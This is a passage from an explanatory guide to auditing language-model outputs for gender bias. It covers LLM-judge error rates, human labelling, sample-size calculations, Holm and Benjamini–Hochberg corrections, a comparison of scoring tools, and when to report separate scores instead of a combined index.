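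*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, LLM judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the better one appear worse.

A correction is only as good as the human labels it uses. Labellers who know that a message is for a woman may read it as more hesitant, so the auditor should conceal the target group and replace words such as "sister" with neutral ones. Some judgements are also subjective, and if men and women disagree about whether a message is pushy, averaging their ratings hides the disagreement. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes estimating each group's ratings separately and collecting more human labels from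 the groups whose views the language model predicts worst.

### How many texts does an audit need?

The answer depends mainly on the smallest gap that the auditor wants to detect. For two groups of independent texts, a standard formula gives the number needed per group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The gap, *d*, is measured in standard deviations. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a gap of 0.3, roughly the size of GPT-4o's PBI gap, *n* is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3², or about 175.

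| Gap in standard deviations | Independent texts per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of texts. An auditor who plans for a gap of 0.3 will therefore usually miss one of 0.1.

Paired prompts can reduce these numbers. With the invented values used earlier, either 140 requests with one message per version or 48 requests with four messages per version would be enough to detect a gap of 0.3. The second design uses fewer requests but more texts, 192 per group instead of 140. A pilot study with a few dozen requests would provide real values for the calculation.

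An audit that finds no significant gap hasn't shown that the groups are treated equally. To show that they are, the auditor should decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter, and check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that range. If the limit is 0.1 standard deviations either way, this takes at least 770 independent texts per group, even if the estimated gap is exactly zero.

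### Testing many features

An audit that tests many features needs to correct for chance results. *evalci* (2026) describes software that compares language models and offers two common correction methods. Holm's method limits the chance of getting any false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Suppose an auditor tests four features and gets these p-values:

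| Feature | p-value | Significant with Holm? | Significant with Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| Warmth | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| Directives | 0.030 | No | Yes |
| Reader's agency | 0.200 | No | No |

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Warmth fails because its p-value of 0.020 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/4, the next with 0.05 × 2/4 and so on, and treats every result up to the largest passing p-value as significant. Directives pass because their p-value of 0.030 is below 0.05 × 3/4, or 0.0375.

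The Holm correction suits an audit that will be used to accuse a company of bias, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for features to examine further. Either correction has to cover every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. Choosing one main feature before testing reduces the multiple-testing problem.

For each feature, the report should give the gap in its original units, its size in standard deviations and a confidence interval. "Messages to women had 4 more hedges per 100 claims (95% interval 1 to 7)" is more useful than "p = 0.01", because readers can judge whether a difference of that size matters.

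### Choosing a scoring tool

| | Word list | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Almost nothing per text | Often thousands of labelled examples at the start, then very little | No training, but a fee or computing time for every text |
| **Transparency** | Anyone can see which words counted | The training data can be public, but reasons for a score are hard to see | The prompt can be public, but a stated reason may not be the real one |
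| **Typical errors** | Misses context, such as the two senses of "can" | Works less well on texts unlike its training data | Changes with the model, prompt and order of texts, and may apply stereotypes |
| **Best use** | Clear features, and checks on other tools | Large audits of one kind of text | Features that depend on context |

LLM judges are convenient because an auditor can describe a feature in plain English, but their labels can easily mislead. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect.

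Choosing among models and prompts after seeing the results made wrong conclusions much more likely. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect in 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed none, and reversed the effect in 68.3% of cases where there was a real one. An auditor should therefore fix the judge, its version and its prompt in advance, and report every combination tried.

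Newer judges are probably more accurate, but overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups. Baumann and colleagues also found that a model's performance on a task explained only a small part of the risk. Error rates were highest for results close to the significance threshold, approaching 70%.

With only 100 hand labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Correction methods such as the one by Egami and colleagues reduced false positives to the expected level, but could increase the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. An audit looking for a small gap therefore needs far more than 100 hand labels, whichever tool it uses.

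An audit of short campaign messages can sensibly combine an LLM judge to score every text, a random hand-labelled sample from each group to correct the judge's scores, and a word list to show readers which phrases differ. If the three methods give different directions for a gap between groups, the auditor should read the messages before reporting a gap.

### When should an audit report separate scores?

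Separate scores for agency, hedges and commands should be the default, because they require fewer assumptions than a combined index. An index also needs structural validity, meaning that its formula matches how the parts relate to the concept being measured. If the formula is wrong, accurate counts can still produce a misleading total.

An audit can reasonably combine its scores for agency, certainty and imperatives into a single number if the auditor can justify that number's definition and weights, and if it predicts readers' judgements of new messages at least as well as the separate scores do.

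The auditor should report separate scores without combining them into an index if the gaps point in different directions, if many texts lack one of the scores, or if a feature affects groups of readers differently. The PBI has the first two problems, and research on assertive messages suggests that it may have the third. Even if an index is well validated, the auditor should also report its component scores, so that a developer who wants to close a gap knows which wording to change.
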